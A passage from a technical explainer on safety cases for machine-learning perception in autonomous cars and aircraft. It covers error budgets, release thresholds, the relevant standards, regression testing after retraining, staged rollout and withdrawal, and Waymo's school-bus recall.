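The proof also assumes that any command that is safe in the riskiest state is safe in every less risky one. This assumption is reasonable for the distance to the vehicle ahead, where braking for the shortest possible distance is also safe for longer ones. It can fail for lane keeping, because the car may be on either side of the centre. Suppose the invented car could be anywhere from 0.30 m right to 0.35 m left of the centre. The riskiest position is 0.35 m left, so the controller steers 0.175 m to the right. If the car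 is actually 0.30 m right of the centre, this takes it to 0.475 m right of the centre, outside its permitted range.

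## Deciding on release, and deciding again after retraining

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Its top-level claim covers the whole system, such as that the lane-keeping car stays within 0.4 m of the lane centre throughout its ODD. Smaller claims, each with its own evidence, support the top-level claim. The thresholds in this example are invented. Real developers should fix theirs before they see any results.

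| Claim | Measure | Threshold fixed in advance | Evidence | On failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The controller can absorb the permitted error | Largest deviation with errors of 0.30 m and gusts of 0.05 m per step | 0.40 m | Calculation, checked on a test track | Redesign the controller |
| The model stays within the error budget | Upper limit on the 99.9th percentile of the error, in every slice of the ODD | 0.30 m | 10,000 independent labelled images per slice | Retrain or narrow the ODD |
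| The tests cover the ODD | Pairs of operating conditions tested | All 700 | Records of the test drives | Collect the missing drives or narrow the ODD |
| Training again gives similar errors | Range of the tail limit over five runs | A quarter of the remaining budget | Five runs tested on the same images | Add data and retrain |
| The car stays in its lane when the model steers | Lane departures | None in 30,000 hours | Simulation, checked against real drives | Retrain or redesign the controller |
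| The car copes with a sudden perception failure | Planted failures after which it stays in its lane | 60 of 60 | Tests on a closed track | Add a fallback |
| Few kinds of failure remain undiscovered | Planted faults that a search finds | 19 of 20 | Search in simulation | Refuse release |

The claims depend on each other. If the real car has a delay of 0.1 seconds, the worst-case error budget falls to 0.14 m, and the threshold in the second row has to fall too. The claims also depend on assumptions, such as a clean lens and correct labels, so the safety case has to list those assumptions and explain how the developers checked them.

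In *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, Thomas and Conrad (2025) advise developers to write the safety case while they build the system and to use it to guide their decisions. This can save a lot of work, since developers who discover the delay early can change the controller before they collect 10,000 images for every slice.

### Refusing a model with a low average error

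Suppose a candidate model has an average error of 0.035 m, compared with 0.040 m for the model it would replace. The developers' limit on the average is 0.05 m, so the candidate passes. But on wet roads in low sun, its average error is 0.12 m and its tail limit is 0.42 m. These conditions make up only 1% of driving, so they add less than a millimetre to the overall average.

The tail limit is the fifth-largest of 10,000 errors, so about 5 frames in 10,000 in this slice have errors of 0.42 m or more. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would spend 100 hours a day in these conditions and record about 1,800 such frames. If these frames come in runs of 50 with errors to the same side, the fleet would have 36 incidents a day. Even without wind, a constant error of 0.42 m takes the car out of its permitted range in half a second.

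The developers consider each possible response:

- A different controller would not help, because any controller that steers the estimated deviation to zero leaves the car off centre by the full size of a constant error.
- They could exclude wet roads in low sun from the ODD, but the car's rain sensor cannot detect a road that is still wet after the rain has stopped. They would have to exclude low sun altogether, and they had decided at the start that the car must be able to drive at dusk.
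- A fallback would need a second source of position, which this car does not have.

That leaves retraining with more drives on wet roads. Until a retrained model passes, they refuse release.

### What the standards require

ISO 21448 (2022) is the main standard for road-vehicle hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as a network mistaking wet tar for a lane line. Developers have to identify the conditions that trigger these hazards, define the acceptable risk, set validation targets and search for hazardous scenarios they don't yet know about. The standard doesn't set the numbers, so developers have to choose them and also decide how to divide the acceptable risk between the perception model and the rest of the car.

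ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) applies specifically to AI in road vehicles. According to Thomas and Conrad, it addresses unsafe behaviour caused by inadequate outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors in AI components. It gives general guidance on system architecture, but developers have to find the architecture that suits their own hazards. Thomas and Conrad consider this step essential because a single machine-learning component cannot reach the safety level that most safety-critical uses require. They suggest measures such as checking the network with a conventional component and comparing the network's output with maps.

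UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, concentrates on the safety case. It lists topics and common mistakes that the case must address, and it requires independent assessment. Developers also have to define indicators that show during operation whether their claims still hold. The standard doesn't set a minimum performance or prescribe a design or test.

AMLAS, from the University of York, is a method for building the part of the safety case that concerns a machine-learning component. Its six stages are scoping, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment, and each has a template for the argument. For the lane model, the safety requirements stage would turn the 0.4 m limit into the error budget of 0.30 m, and the verification stage would test the model on data its developers had not used. AMLAS relies on an existing safety analysis of the whole vehicle,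 so it cannot supply the 0.4 m limit.

In aviation, EASA's proposal NPA 2025-07 covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal applies to AI that assists people or works in a team with them and is based on supervised or unsupervised learning. It could therefore cover a network that finds the runway while a pilot supervises the landing, but would not cover a landing system without human oversight.

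In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes AI assurance as evidence that a system works safely and reliably within its declared operational domain. This includes data controls, robustness tests, performance monitoring and configuration control. EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants whether their evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how they will detect declining performance after deployment. Applicants must define the operational domain themselves, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* notes that developers have no further guidance on how to do so.

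EASA also wants approved organisations to qualify AI-based tools if they rely on the tools' output for safety without checking it independently. If the lane model's developers worked under this rule and used a second network to label their test images, they would have to check those labels independently or qualify the labelling network.

### Where the rules stand in late 2026

EASA published NPA 2025-07 on 10 November 2025, and the comment period ended in March 2026. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. EASA had also not yet published its planned second proposal, for individual areas of aviation.

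The joint machine-learning standard from the aviation standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE is also unfinished. EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists the standard, ED-324 (ARP6983 at SAE), as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The target had been the end of 2024 (Thomas and Conrad) and then June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). The supporting information and use cases are due in mid-2027.

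The UN rules on automated driving are further along. The UN adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). There are two sets of rules because countries belong to different treaties. One is a global technical regulation, which countries have to write into their own law. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), this regulation requires a safety management system, a safety case, monitoring after deployment, and tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads.

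The other is a UN Regulation for approving vehicles. Autonomous Vehicle International reported that the rules would enter into force in about a month. That seems too early for the UN Regulation, because the treaty gives countries six months to object after the UN notifies them, so it is probably not yet in force in early December. When it does enter into force, it will apply only in countries that have not objected or opted out of applying it from that date (United Nations, 2026).

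In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international motoring federation, calls the UN rules a beginning rather than a "definitive validation of this technology". In May, the UN working group still listed system updates, thresholds and in-service monitoring among the topics for further work (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

### When a new model fixes old errors and makes new ones

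Suppose the developers test an old and a new lane model on the same 10,000 ten-second drives. A drive counts as a failure if the error exceeds 0.30 m in any frame.

| | New model passes | New model fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model passes** | 9,740 | 60 |
| **Old model fails** | 100 | 100 |

The new model fixes 100 failures and introduces 60, so the total falls from 200 to 160. This drop is unlikely to be due to chance. If the models were equally good, the 160 drives on which they differ would split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 100 to 60 would occur only about 0.2% of the time.

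But 42 of the 60 new failures are in night rain, which accounts for 200 of the drives. The old model failed 10 of these drives. The new model fixes 2 of those failures but adds 42, so it fails 50, and the failure rate in night rain rises from 5% to 25%. Everywhere else the rate falls from 1.9% to 1.1%. A safety driver who has learned to trust the car in night rain may also be slower to intervene there.

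To see how much of the change in results comes from the random seed, the developers can retrain the old model with a different seed and count the drives whose outcome changes. If changing the seed alone produces 50 new failures, the training procedure is the main problem. The candidate model's new failures still count against its release, whatever caused them.

#### Case-by-case regression tests

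A regression test checks whether a new version still handles cases that an earlier one handled. The developers keep a library of drives containing such cases and add every failure from real operation once they have fixed it. A new failure in a critical slice, or on a drive from an earlier incident, blocks the release. For other new failures, the developers simulate the closed loop to see whether the car would leave its permitted range.

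The developers should compare the size of the errors as well as the number of failures. A drive whose largest error grows from 0.29 to 0.31 m becomes a failure, while one whose largest error grows from 0.05 to 0.29 m still passes, even though the model has become much worse on that drive. They could therefore review every drive whose largest error grows by more than 0.10 m.

As with any reused test set, the developers still need fresh drives to estimate the failure rate.

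### Which evidence expires

Retraining changes the perception model but not the road, the car or the controller, so the developers do not have to repeat everything.

| Evidence | Status after retraining |
|---|---|
| Error budget | Valid if the controller, vehicle and delay stay the same |
| ODD coverage, counted in bins | Valid for the same test drives |
| Coverage in the model's learned features | Expired |
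| Error bounds, slopes and perception contracts | Expired |
| Error stability across training runs | Valid only if the data and training procedure barely change |
| Closed-loop tests | Expired |
| Monitors of speed, location or rain | Valid |
| Monitors that use the network's features or confidence | Expired |
| Distance driven with the old model | Indirect evidence only |

A new model can invalidate even the error budget. A larger network may take longer to process each image, and the added delay reduces the error the controller can tolerate. Developers need to record which versions of the model, data and software each test used, or they cannot tell which results still apply.

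### Silent trials, staged rollout and withdrawal

In a silent trial, often called shadow mode, the new model runs in the car beside the old one. The car records the new model's estimates but does not use them. At ten hours a day, 100 cars collect 7,000 hours in a week. The developers first label the images on which the two models' estimates differ by more than 0.60 m, twice the error budget. Like replay, the trial cannot show where the new model's own errors would take the car.

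A staged rollout limits the harm from faults that the trial missed. Suppose the new model causes one lane departure per 1,000 hours. If ten cars use it for ten hours a day over two weeks, they drive 1,400 hours, average 1.4 departures and have a 75% chance of revealing the fault. A fleet of 1,000 cars would have about 140 departures in the same two weeks. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 hours has only a 1.4% chance of appearing in the first stage, so later stages need close monitoring as well. The first cars should also drive in the conditions where the regression tests found changes, because two dry weeks in June would not reveal the problem in night rain.

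Developers should set the criteria for withdrawal before the rollout begins. Suppose they accept one driver intervention per 1,000 hours, and so expect ten in the first 10,000 hours. If they withdraw the model when there are 17 or more in that time, they have about a 3% chance of withdrawing a model that meets the target and a 78% chance of withdrawing one with twice the permitted rate. Some events, such as a collision caused by a perception error, should lead to withdrawal the first time they occur.

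An operator can withdraw a new model only if it has something safe to return to. If the old model has the same fault, the operator can instead narrow the operational design domain (ODD), as Waymo did when it restricted freeway driving after its robotaxis had entered closed lanes.

### Waymo's school-bus fix

Waymo's robotaxis regressed after a software update, although this example concerns driving behaviour and does not isolate perception. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars already had features to stop them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After this change, the software could determine that a car stopped or stopping for a school bus was in the way, and the car could drive on while the bus's stop arm was still out.

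The features that made the cars drive on already existed, but they caused this problem only after the prediction method changed. A retrained perception model could trigger a fault in an unchanged controller in the same way, so the developers have to run regression tests on the whole car.

The first known incident was on 22 September. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October, and the corrected software reached the last affected cars on 17 November, eight weeks after the first incident. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. If it had decided in advance to withdraw a release as soon as a car passed a stopped school bus, it could have acted in September. But returning to the earlier release would also have undone any improvements in the August one.

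Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported in December 2025 that Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and would not suspend service in school districts, although Texas authorities had asked it to. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query involves 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

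NHTSA's notice states that most of the incidents identified in its earlier investigation happened after 17 November 2025, so cars were still passing stopped school buses after the fix. The fix may still have reduced the rate of incidents, because the period after it may have been much longer than the period before. If there had been 12 incidents in the two months before the fix and 18 in the six months after it, 60% would have come afterwards, but the monthly rate would have halved. The notice gives no counts, mileage or number of encounters with school buses, so nobody can calculate the real rate from it.

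At least one later incident had a different cause from the one in the recall. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigation agency, describes a robotaxi in Austin that stopped for a school bus on 12 January. The car sent a query to a human remote assistant about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on. The query suggests that the car's software was uncertain about what it had detected.

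Waymo says it has received no citations for passing school buses since March 2026 (Wilson, 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*). But police do not see every violation, and school buses run less often in summer. A better test would count violations per encounter with a stopped bus. By the zero-failure rule, 3,000 independent encounters without a violation would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. Wilson also reports Waymo's view that recall procedures do not suit software that changes continuously. Frequent updates make faults quicker to correct, but each one can also introduce a regression. A fix therefore needs a measure of success, whether it is released as a recall or a routine update.

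### Fixed thresholds and expert judgement

Fixing numerical thresholds months before release makes it harder to rationalise a bad result and lets an outside assessor check the decision. When a launch date is close and the tail limit comes out at 0.31 m against a threshold of 0.30 m, the people who built the model can easily find reasons why 0.31 is as good as 0.30.

Choosing the limit still takes judgement. Thomas and Conrad describe three ways to set acceptance criteria for trains: follow an established code of practice, estimate the risk explicitly, or compare the system with a similar one already in use. No general code of practice exists yet for safety-critical machine learning. The German project safe.trAIn uses explicit estimates and considers a 1% probability of failure on demand appropriate. If each demand is an obstacle that the system has to detect, detecting 300 independent obstacles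 without a miss would show with 95% confidence that the system meets this limit.

Comparisons with human train drivers give conflicting targets. A simple assumption of one human error per 1,000 hours leads to a strict target. But Thomas and Conrad cite research that found drivers can avoid only 30% of obstacle collisions even in good visibility. That figure would justify a much looser target.

Expert judgement can catch problems that thresholds miss, because thresholds cover only what somebody thought to measure. A test driver may notice that the car twitches whenever it crosses a strip of tar, even though every error stays within its limit. Judgement is also useful near a threshold, because the difference between 0.299 and 0.301 m is smaller than the sampling error. But nobody can judge from experience whether a failure occurs once in a million frames or once in ten million, and two panels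 of experts may reach different decisions on the same evidence.

A sensible compromise is to let experts reject a model that meets every threshold, but not let them release one that misses any. If they think a threshold is wrong, they have to change it in writing and test the model again on new data.

This rule has a drawback after an update, because refusing the new model leaves the old one on the road. In the example with 10,000 drives, the old model fails 190 drives outside night rain, and the new one fails 110. The developers could use the old model in night rain and the new one everywhere else, which would reduce the total to 120 failures, fewer than either model alone. But the car would have to recognise night rain reliably. The estimate could also jump when the car switches models, so the developers would have to test the switch.
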